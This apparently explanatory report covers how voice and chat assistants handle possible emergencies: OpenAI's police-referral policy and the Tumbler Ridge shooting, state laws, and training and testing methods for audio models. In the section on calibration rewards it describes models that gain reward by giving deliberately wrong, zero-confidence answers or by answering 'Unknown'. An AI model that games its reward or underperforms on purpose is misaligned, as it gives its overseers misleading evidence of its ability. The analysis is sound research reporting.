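The feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up. OpenAI says ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone typing to it shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That could be too late, because the contact must first accept an invitation and has a week to do so. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

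Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others and may not want to nominate a contact. But when the psychologist Ursula Whiteside held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

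Makers of home assistants can ask more easily, because the owner of a new smart speaker already has to connect it to the Wi-Fi. They could use the setup app to ask for an emergency contact and for instructions on what the speaker should do if it hears something alarming and gets no reply. Consent given this way is much clearer than anything an assistant could infer from a half-heard sentence. But the owner may not live alone, so each adult in the household should be able to choose their own contact.

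### When a company tells the police

OpenAI contacts the police about some users without their consent, but its published policy limits this to cases where other people are in danger. Automated tools flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation. If OpenAI finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. For people at risk of harming themselves, the policy instead describes crisis resources and alerts to parents or chosen contacts.

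The main dispute over this threshold concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI closed it for breaking the usage policy. The company didn't refer it to the police because staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also confirmed that staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

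It is less clear who made the decision and whether they went against the reviewers' advice. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of imminent risk and recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided not to.

Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued on 2 September 2026, alleging that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the claim that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, alleging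 that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff.

These accounts aren't all independent. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province, in its claim about Altman, cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The lawsuit and the newspaper report therefore rely at least partly on the same people.

Much depends on what the shooter wrote. The province alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack, while O'Leary's letter says reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. The conversations might settle this, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

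Even on OpenAI's account, its test may have been poorly suited to this kind of danger. Reviewers could have been right that nothing was imminent in June, since the attack came nearly eight months after the ban. Asking whether danger is imminent makes sense when deciding whether to send an ambulance tonight. But a threat that develops over months leaves time for a slower, gentler response than an armed one, such as a local officer or mental health worker talking to the family. Closing the account didn't warn anyone who could do this, and the shooter kept using ChatGPT.

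Hindsight can also easily lead people to set the threshold too low. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 accounts with equally disturbing talk of guns, and one belongs to a future attacker. Reporting them all would bring 999 other people to the attention of the police. That might be acceptable if each report led to a quiet conversation, but it would be much harder to defend if some led to an incident like the one at Kenwood High School, where officers handcuffed a teenager over a bag of crisps. Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack in February.

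OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to make a referral, and that it would now refer the 2025 account. O'Leary thereby admitted that the old criteria would miss a case the company now thinks it should report, but did not admit that executives overruled anyone.

### Two hundred referrals, out of how many?

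OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many conversations or users the referrals came from. It also didn't say which countries received them or how many led to arrests.

Without those numbers, it's impossible to tell from the total whether the new threshold works. The total would be the same whether 150 of the people had been about to attack someone or only two. A sharp rise since 2025 would also be hard to interpret, because looser criteria produce more referrals even if users haven't become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026, but those are government requests to the company for data, so they don't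 provide a baseline.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

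If the lawyer is right, the police received partial evidence that was easy to misunderstand. "Yes, do it tonight" means something very different in reply to a question about murder than in reply to one about a short story. Sharing less of a conversation protects privacy, but police who may arrest somebody based on what they receive need enough context to notice a mistake.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't said exactly which figures it will include. The most useful figures would be the share of referrals in which police found a real danger, and the number of attacks by users whom staff had reviewed and not referred. Together, these would give some idea of both false alarms and missed threats.

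### What companies and lawmakers have written down

Published rules cover directing people to help more than contacting someone on their behalf. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, has its Claude models point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, and businesses that build products on Claude can't turn this off. The document doesn't specify how likely a danger must be for life to count as "at risk", so it leaves open how Claude should treat a sentence it may have misheard.

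The constitution is more cautious about Claude contacting outsiders on its own initiative. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to all but rule out reporting serious human misconduct to outside parties without authorisation, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet and mistakes could do a lot of harm. An overdose isn't misconduct, so this doesn't settle whether Claude could call an ambulance for one. But the same reasons count against letting a model call the police about a suspected crime it has half heard.

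OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI makes harm minimisation one of five guiding values and argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Sobbing from the next room is one such situation, since nobody has asked the assistant for anything. But this general value doesn't specify how sure the assistant must be before it speaks up or alerts a relative. The company's safety policy is more concrete about conversations, where ChatGPT offers local crisis resources, encourages people to contact professionals or loved ones, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help.

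The US states of New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing, humanlike relationships with their users. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which must include referring them to a crisis service such as a hotline. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, Senate Bill 243, in January 2026. Neither law requires the company to alert a relative or the police. British Columbia's attorney general has asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

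As enacted, neither state law has a rule for speech that the software may have misheard or for a camera image of someone on the floor. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect what users express, which could arguably include a crying voice, but it sets no error rate. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes stand-alone smart speakers that act as voice assistants, as long as they don't sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A companion app could therefore be legally required to show a crisis line when a user messages "I took all the pills," if the words express self-harm, while an ordinary kitchen speaker that picks up the same sentence might have no such duty.

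From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also report each year how many crisis referrals they showed to users. That count will include referrals shown to people who were in no danger and leave out people whose distress the software missed.

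## Training the behaviour

A developer can't write an instruction for every half-heard sentence, so an assistant must learn much of its behaviour in training. The training examples determine which situations the model can tell apart, and how its mistakes are scored determines how readily it raises a possible emergency.

### What the examples have to contain

A single recording of "I took all the pills" labelled "emergency" would mainly teach a model to react to the word "pills". The model needs recordings that differ in only one respect but call for different responses.

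| What the assistant hears | Right response |
|---|---|
| "I took all the bills", clear and calm | Stay silent |
| "I took all the pills", calm, from someone who reports the evening dose every night | Record the dose |
| The same words from someone crying | Ask how many they took |
| "I took all the …", with the last word lost under the television | Ask what they took |
| "Thirty", in reply to the question | Call for help |
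| More crying after the call | Keep talking, but don't call again |

*I'll Keep an Ear Out* (Yadav, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows why training should include sounds the user already knows about. The researchers trained an audio model at Meta to alert deaf and hard-of-hearing people to a sound they had asked about, such as a barking dog. The examples covered a sound that had just started, one already under way, an unrelated sound, and a relevant sound that the user already knew about. Half called for an alert and half for silence. Before training, the model avoided repeating an alert in only 0.2% of cases. After training, it avoided this every time, at least on short, clean clips.

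However, training on clean clips did not prepare the model well for real kitchens. It stayed silent for only 10.1% of unrelated sounds in kitchen recordings, compared with 99.4% in clean clips. A version trained only to name sounds stayed silent for 96.1% of the unrelated sounds, but it missed half of the relevant sounds as they began. Yadav and colleagues expect more varied training recordings to solve this problem, but they haven't tested it.

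Developers often create noisy examples by mixing noise into clean recordings and keeping the original labels, which is risky when the label is an action. If noise drowns out the word "pills" and the label is still "call an ambulance", the model learns to call after hearing a mumble. A developer could relabel the noisy copy "ask". Another option is to label each recording with what really happened and train the model to estimate the probability of an emergency, so that it gives an intermediate estimate when a garbled sentence could be harmless or dangerous. This argument is based on how training works rather than on experimental results.

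A stage that reads transcripts also needs examples of transcription errors. *AudioGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter with separate detectors for sound and text, turned text into synthetic speech and transcribed it again to expose the text detector to a speech recogniser's mistakes.

### Deciding every 400 milliseconds

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Interaction Model*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, to listen continuously and decide for itself when to speak. The result, Audio-Interaction, repeats three steps:

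1. Perceive. It takes in the next 400 milliseconds of sound and adds them to what it has already heard.
2. Decide. It outputs a marker for either silence or a response.
3. Respond. If it chose a response, it writes one while new sound waits in a queue.

Shorter chunks of 200 milliseconds contained too little information, and the model's score on a general audio test fell from 58 to 50. Chunks of 800 milliseconds increased the delay from 392 to 786 milliseconds.

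The training loss has two parts:

loss = −log P(correct text) − λ log P(correct marker)

The number λ sets how much timing counts relative to wording. Raising λ from 1 to 2 improved marker accuracy only from 96.7% to 96.9% and slightly lowered the general audio score, so Xie and colleagues used 1. λ can't make a missed emergency count more than a false alarm, because it multiplies the loss for both by the same amount.

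To get enough training data, the researchers joined short clips into longer scenes. The model could have used abrupt joins to predict when something important was about to happen, so the researchers smoothed the edges. Without smoothing, marker accuracy fell from 92% to 85% in an intermediate version of the model. About 84% of the 171,000 clips for unprompted responses were computer-generated, partly because real recordings of dangerous sounds are scarce. The added noise had at most about a third of the power of the main sound, so the training did not cover a television drowning out a speaker.

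The data also included harmless sounds as negative examples. A language model labelled clips "silent" by default and "respond" only for acute physical distress, severe weather or natural hazards, fire or equipment damage, and other safety-critical signals. Xie and colleagues discarded clips it marked "borderline". This kept doubtful labels out of the training data but removed many of the cases where an assistant should ask a question. The trained model could phrase a response as a question, but it has no separate marker for asking.

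Xie and colleagues tested the model on Proactive-Sound-Bench, a set of 644 sound events they designed. The model should respond to some events with a useful warning or advice and stay silent after others. The researchers presented the events singly and in sequences of similar events.

| Model | Single events, % correct | Sequences, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-Interaction | 61.2 | 62.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
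| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 58.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (the starting model) | 41.0 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.0 | 50.8 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 8.9 | 3.0 |

Training raised the model's score by 20 points on single events and 34 on sequences, but the trained model still got almost four in ten wrong. Its lowest score on single events was 56.4%, for human sounds, the category that includes falls and physical distress. False alarms made up 59.8% of its errors and often followed harmless sounds such as a sigh or tearing paper. If that share holds for single events, the model raised about 150 false alarms on them and missed about 100 that needed a response.

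The model was right 58.9% of the time on about two hours of natural recordings, which included staged safety events at home, and 62.0% of the time on matched synthetic recordings. Its behaviour carried over fairly well to the natural recordings, but two hours is far too short to show how often it would disturb a household over several months.

### Training a model to act on a voice

The realtime voice systems that closed the crying caller's 911 call could mostly detect the crying. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to close this kind of gap between what a model can detect and what it does. Their starting point was that Qwen3-Omni, an open speech model, took more account of a speaker's voice when reminded to in the prompt.

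Their method turns the reminder into a habit. The model first answers a recording without the reminder. The researchers then run the same model over that answer with the reminder in place, and record the probability it gives to every possible next token. Training moves the unprompted probabilities, p, towards the prompted ones, q, by reducing

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the total is zero when p and q match. The method needs recordings but no human labels or model answers.

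Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 recordings in which a child was speaking or could be heard in the background. Its score on VoxSafeBench, which tests whether a model's reply takes account of such cues, rose from 14.6% to 40.3%, compared with 29.0% with the reminder alone. Its score on the part of the test about emotional voices rose from 0% to 55.6%, although none of the training recordings were chosen for emotion.

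The side effects were small. Scores on three tests of general ability changed by less than 0.4 points. When the researchers replaced the worrying cue with a harmless one, such as an adult's voice instead of a child's, the trained model was wrongly cautious 3.4% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the original model with the reminder. But by the third turn of a conversation, the trained model took account of the worrying cue in only 7.9% of cases. This is a serious weakness because the assistant may overlook a person's crying once they answer its question with "I'm fine".

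ParaBridge also needs a reminder that works. Training helped less on another speech model, where the reminder had less effect. Similar instructions almost never worked in the 911 scenario, so the method would have very little to copy there.

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models examples of the right answers. The researchers generated 4,500 sentences for which the best reply depends on the speaker's age, gender or emotion, and produced each in two contrasting synthetic voices. GPT-4.1 wrote a suitable reply to each of the 9,000 recordings. Both recordings of a sentence had the same words, so a model could learn to reply to them differently only by using the voice.

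In both models they studied, information about the voice faded after the first seven of 28 layers, as information about meaning became stronger. Yang and colleagues therefore trained only the first 15 layers. They also added small classifiers that had to identify the relevant kind of cue and the speaker's attribute from the 15th layer:

loss = reply loss + 0.5 × (cue loss + attribute loss)

The researchers tested the models with 70 questions that are riskier when a child asks them, such as how many sleeping pills to take. The share of replies suited to a child rose from 7% to 97% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4% to 99% for Kimi-Audio. The questions were new, but the test apparently used the same 11 synthetic child voices as the training. When the researchers tried other voices in a test about gender, Kimi-Audio's success rate fell from 96.5% to as low as 68.5%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's stayed at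 90% or above.

Emotion was the hardest cue: the trained models responded suitably in 74.5% and 80.5% of cases, even though the speech software was set to sound "very" sad, angry or fearful. Quiet crying in a real bedroom would probably be harder. Both models also lost about one point on a test of general helpfulness.

The two studies seem to disagree about where a model needs to change. ParaBridge altered almost nothing before the last two layers, whereas Yang and colleagues found that training only the later layers worked poorly, especially for emotion. This may be because they used different models. A model whose last layers still contain the information about the voice may only need to learn to use it, but if the information has weakened by then, training has to start earlier. Developers can use probes to check for the information, as Zhou did for the distance between a worker and an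 excavator.

### Rewards that teach alarm or silence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 situations are emergencies, and 50 of the 1,000 look suspicious, including nine of the emergencies. The table compares four behaviours under two simple rewards and the earlier cost table.

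| Behaviour | +1 for each emergency caught | Same, minus 0.5 for every alarm | Total harm from the cost table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 10 | −490 | 99,100 |
| Call in the 50 suspicious situations | 9 | −16 | 5,190 |
| Ask in the 50 suspicious situations | 0 | 0 | 1,941 |
| Always carry on | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

If only caught emergencies earn a reward, the model scores highest by calling every time. With a flat penalty of 0.5 for every alarm, calling raises the expected score only when the chance of an emergency is above 50%. In the suspicious situations the chance is 18%, so the model learns never to call. Neither reward gives it a reason to ask, although asking in the suspicious situations does the least harm.

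The result also depends on how much harm a needless question counts for. If each one counts as 1 unit, asking in all 1,000 situations would do 1,990 units of harm, only slightly more than asking in just the 50 that look suspicious, so a model trained with that value might pester everyone. At 10 units each, asking every time would do 10,900 units of harm, compared with 2,310 for asking only in the 50.

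Liang, Homsi and Datta (2026), in *SHUSH*, found a similar problem in MMDuet2, a video assistant that decides when to comment. It made 6,961 comments on 1,723 events. Its training reward divided the penalty for comments at the wrong time by the number of quiet moments, so each mistake cost less as the video got quieter. Liang and colleagues calculate that speaking pays when the chance of being right exceeds

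κ / (ρ + κ)

where κ is the cost of a wrong comment and ρ is the reward for a right one. With one event and 100 quiet moments, a wrong comment costs 0.005 and a perfect one earns up to 2.625, so speaking pays at a probability of only 0.2%. Such a reward would be especially unsuitable for a home monitor, which spends nearly all its time waiting.

The researchers' replacement gives credit for only one comment per event and penalises every extra comment and every missed event. A version that put more weight on missed events cut the number of comments per event from 4.04 to 1.63 and doubled the share that were right, from 16% to 32%, but it caught 52% of events, down from 65%. A version that penalised wrong comments more heavily was right 42% of the time but caught only 30% of events. The experiment shows that changing the penalty for each kind of error changes behaviour, although the videos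 were not about emergencies and the researchers chose the penalties by hand.

Models that learn from labelled examples can also become too quiet. According to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), which describes another video model, moments of silence so outnumber replies that if each moment has equal weight, the model "simply learns to stay silent". The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* and *Beyond Answering* (2026) both give silence and replies equal total weight, and reduce the weight of decisions the model already gets right with confidence.

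This rebalancing makes a model speak up more often, but it also distorts the model's probabilities. A model trained as if half of all situations were emergencies might output a 90% chance of one. If only one in 10,000 situations is really an emergency, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.09%. A developer has to correct for this before comparing the model's estimate with the threshold for acting.

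Weighting errors by their cost has a similar effect. Suppose training counts each emergency w times as heavily as a harmless situation. With the usual logarithmic loss, a model that should estimate a probability p learns to output

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With the earlier harms of 990 for a miss and 100 for a needless call, w is 9.9. The output then passes 50% when the true probability passes 9.2%, which is the correct threshold for an assistant that can't ask. But the output now combines probability with harm, so a developer who later changes the harm values has to undo the old weighting or retrain the model.

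For hospital triage, *CRS-Triage* (2026) uses a penalty that grows with each level of urgency by which the model is wrong, and grows faster when the model underestimates the danger. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) gives extra credit for recognising emergencies but rejects any program with less than 50% accuracy, to exclude those that always answer "emergency". This threshold wouldn't help much in a home, where emergencies are so rare that a program that never raised an alarm could be 99.99% accurate.

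### Rewarding honest probabilities and useful questions

A developer can train a model to avoid both constant alarm and constant silence by rewarding it for estimating the probability of an emergency accurately. A later step can then weigh the harms of false alarms and missed emergencies. The reward can use the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise. On average, this penalty is smallest when the model states the true probability.

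Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with a reward for correct answers:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states that probability honestly, the expected reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its confidence. On questions that required combining several facts, this cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy slipped only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of question the error was still 0.21, so an assistant would need checking on household speech.

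*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the confidence penalty counts twice as much as correctness, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below half. In one experiment on difficult maths problems, this weighting reduced a small model's accuracy from between 39% and 53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. Models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes answered "Unknown". An assistant with the same incentive could stop trying to interpret the sentences that are hardest to hear.

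A model can make its forecast right by failing on purpose only when it chooses the answer being graded, not when the label records whether there was an emergency. But the Brier score also barely penalises underestimating the chance of a rare emergency. For the calm speaker with a 2.1% chance of an overdose, stating 0% adds only 0.0004 to the average penalty, although the difference determines whether the assistant should ask. A logarithmic score penalises near-zero estimates much more heavily and may suit this case better.

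Models also need training in when to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a study of ambiguous references in conversation, an untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It would have been slightly more accurate if it had never asked. One trained version asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the others.

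*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses fixed rewards: −2 for answering too early, −0.8 for asking an irrelevant question, and 0.8 to 1 for asking a relevant one. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases the reward for a question on how much the reply helps. A separate, unchanging model estimates the probability of the correct outcome with and without the reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second.

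In a real overdose, a "yes" to "Have you taken more than you should?" raised the earlier estimate from 2.1% to 61%, so that question would receive a reward of about 3.4. Confirming "pills" raised the estimate only to 2.5%, for a reward of about 0.2. The reward would therefore favour the question about danger, provided the developer defined the correct outcome as whether there was an overdose. If the developer defined it as the correct transcript, the model would learn to ask whether the person said "pills" or "bills". These training methods have worked on ordinary questions and conversations, but applying them to possible emergencies is still an extrapolation.

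### One trained model or a separate rule

A developer could train a single model to go straight from sound to action, as Xie and colleagues did. The alternative is to have a model estimate the probability of an emergency and use a short, explicit rule to choose the response.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for separating a model's estimate of how likely an emergency is from its advice about what to do. The researchers gave language models written medical cases and asked, in separate queries, how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care and what the patient should do. From the answers, they calculated how many times worse each model implicitly treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral. That ratio varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

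Yamin and colleagues also re-examined an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognised only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, ranked cases by urgency much better than those decisions suggested. Applying a threshold to its probability estimates would have caught more emergencies than the service did, at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers couldn't reproduce the exact service, so this explains only part of the failure.

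*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar result in psychiatric cases, except that nearly all the errors (763 of 786) overestimated the urgency. The chatbots differed mainly in their thresholds, not in how well they ranked the cases, and adjusting the thresholds improved accuracy without increasing missed emergencies.

A developer can also state in the prompt how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that it was five or ten times as bad, the model caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. But Claude models changed their decisions less than the instructions specified, and some smaller models without reasoning barely changed theirs. A rule in ordinary code, by contrast, applies the chosen threshold exactly.

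The explicit rule is also easier to inspect and adjust. If an assistant wrongly calls an ambulance, its log might show an estimate of 60% and a threshold of 52%, and the developer can check whether the estimate was too high or the threshold too low. If dispatch centres are busy enough to justify a threshold of 85%, the developer changes one number. With Audio-Interaction, a developer could adjust the cut-off for the response marker, but this would affect responses to everything from a faulty appliance to a person in distress.

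An important advantage of a single model is that it can use evidence, such as crying, that nobody thought to pass to a separate rule. A sensible compromise is to let one model process the audio, estimate the probability of an emergency and word the questions, while an explicit rule controls calls to relatives or the emergency services. None of these studies tested that arrangement on unclear speech. The developer would need to recheck the rule's thresholds after every retraining, because a new version might give the same recording a different probability.

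## Testing whether the assistant gets it right

Suppose a speaker who is crying has taken an overdose, and the assistant records it as an evening dose. The assistant may have misheard the words, missed the crying, or detected both and still treated the situation as harmless. A developer can distinguish these failures by giving the assistant the same case several times, first in writing and then in forms that are harder to hear or see.

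| Stage | What the assistant receives | What a new failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text | The case in writing, including facts such as "the speaker is crying" | Poor judgement |
| 2. Clean recording or picture | The same case, close to the microphone or in good light | It missed the cue or didn't act on it |
| 3. Degraded recording or picture | The same case with noise, distance, other accents or poor light | Poor recognition |
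| 4. Conversation | A simulated person who may answer, deny or stay silent | Poor questions or a poor response to the answer |

Suppose an assistant handles 90 of 100 emergencies correctly from text, 75 from clean recordings and 50 from recordings with a television in the background. Of the 50 failures in the last test, roughly 10 come from judgement, 15 from the move to sound and 25 from the noise. This breakdown is valid only if every test uses the same cases, since otherwise the later cases might be harder.

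In the third stage, the developer should change one thing at a time, in steps, for example by turning up the television or recording the same speech from one, three and six metres away. The right response may change from one step to the next. If human listeners can't make out the last word of "I took all the …", the assistant should get credit for asking, not for guessing "pills".

Each emergency in the test should also be matched with a similar but harmless case to form a contrastive pair. The assistant should score a point only if it gets both cases right. An assistant that always raises the alarm would get half of the individual cases right but score no points. Under this rule, the image model that called nearly every VERI scene dangerous would score 4 out of 100.

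### Judgement on clean text

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the test of OpenAI's health service that Yamin and colleagues later re-examined. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers varied each of the 60 texts in 16 ways, changing the patient's race and sex, adding a reassuring remark from friends or family, or mentioning an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department now.

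ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52%. Those responses covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it missed no emergencies in 128 responses. The 52% therefore mostly reflects one asthma scenario, although it suggests that the service is weaker when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

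In borderline cases, the reassuring remarks also raised the share of answers that shifted, from 3% to 13%. A home assistant may well hear a relative say "He's fine, he always does this", so its test should include such remarks.

The results on suicidal thoughts were more erratic. One 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with the 988 crisis line in all 16 responses when the text gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also mentioned normal blood tests. Across seven scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

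In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that the banner was "paradoxically inverted", appearing more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. In the supplement, the banner appeared in 17% of responses about active suicidal thoughts with a method and 24% of those without one, but the 24% figure comes entirely from one scenario. The supplement and the main text are also inconsistent about whether a scenario involving alcohol included a method. The blood-test result is much stronger because changing one irrelevant fact reversed the response. A test should therefore include pairs of scenarios where the response should stay the same, as well as pairs where it should change.

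The answer format can also change the score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the standard versions of the same four emergency texts. With the original prompt, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might, the figure was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

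In all the free-text "misses", the model recommended care that the judges scored as "within 24–48 hours", but many of these answers were conditional plans, such as checking blood sugar now and going to the emergency department if it was high. The original prompt told the model to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question. That is a serious flaw in a test for a home assistant, since asking is often the best response. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so the model can ask questions before the researchers score its advice.

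Better formats won't remove every error. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 underestimated the urgency of 4, 8 and 11 of 50 high-risk breathing cases, respectively. An assistant that makes such errors with clear text will probably do no better with muffled speech.

### From a written cue to a voice

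*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the test on which ParaBridge improved a speech model's score, shows how to tell whether a failure comes from handling the text or the sound. It has 22 tasks in English and Chinese about safety, fairness and privacy. In the safety tasks most relevant to emergencies, the words are harmless but the speaker or surroundings should change the reply. For example, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away, or a child asks how to use a power drill.

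The researchers checked that the words alone were harmless and that strong text models usually responded well when the cue was written out. They also asked each speech model directly about the cue, such as whether the speaker was a child. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Cue | Detected when asked | Suitable reply to the recording | Suitable reply with the cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
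| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Gemini usually detected the child's voice and could reply appropriately to a child, but often did not use what it had detected in its reply. It often failed to detect anger, and usually replied poorly even when the text mentioned it, so a developer would need to improve both its detection of anger and its replies. GPT-4o-Audio had the largest gap on slurred speech, which it detected 92.8% of the time but took into account in only 2.7% of replies.

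These tests may overstate how well the models perform. Wang and colleagues chose prominent cues and reminded every model that the voice and surroundings might matter. They also discarded recordings if Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong, which removed 9.2% of the clips with African accents and 6.8% of those with Indian accents. That makes sense for isolating judgement, but a developer who did the same in the third stage would discard some of the recordings the assistant is most likely to get wrong.

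A benchmark can also reward a model for giving the same answer every time. In one task, models had to decide whether a spoken lesson was suitable given the sounds behind it. They correctly judged 47% of the unsuitable recordings and 91% of matched recordings with harmless backgrounds, so they had some ability to tell the two kinds apart but a strong tendency to answer "suitable". The researchers needed the harmless recordings to separate that ability from the tendency, because the 47% alone looks close to guessing.

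### Triage from text, transcripts and audio

In *TriageSim*, Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared text, transcripts and audio more directly. They used hospital records and training manuals to simulate 814 conversations between a patient and a triage nurse, then turned the conversations into speech with four accents. Models had to assign each patient one of five levels of urgency.

The researchers scored agreement with the correct triage level from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), with larger errors counting more. On the Australian triage scale, three text models averaged 0.33 with the original text and 0.31 with Whisper's transcripts. On the American scale, they averaged 0.26 and 0.25. A model that processed the audio directly scored 0.28 and 0.27 on the two scales.

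Srirag and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main difficulty. That is plausible, but a model that already does badly with perfect text can't do much worse with a flawed transcript. The Australian results come from only 57 cases, and the audio model was not one of the text models, so the comparison can't show how switching from text to audio would affect any one model. The recordings were also close to studio quality, with only quiet background noise.

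The averages could also hide a few serious mistakes. In one recording with a Chinese accent, Whisper transcribed "fall" as "four". In Jiang and colleagues' noisy consultations, triage levels stayed stable even though some notes were unsafe. A developer should therefore list every case where the response changed between stages and have someone check whether the change was dangerous.

### Scoring what the assistant does

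Judging the urgency correctly doesn't help if the assistant then does the wrong thing. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, three chatbots underestimated the urgency in 10% to 22% of their responses. But when a crisis response was needed, the three chatbots gave a complete one in only 12, 8 and 4 of 30 cases.

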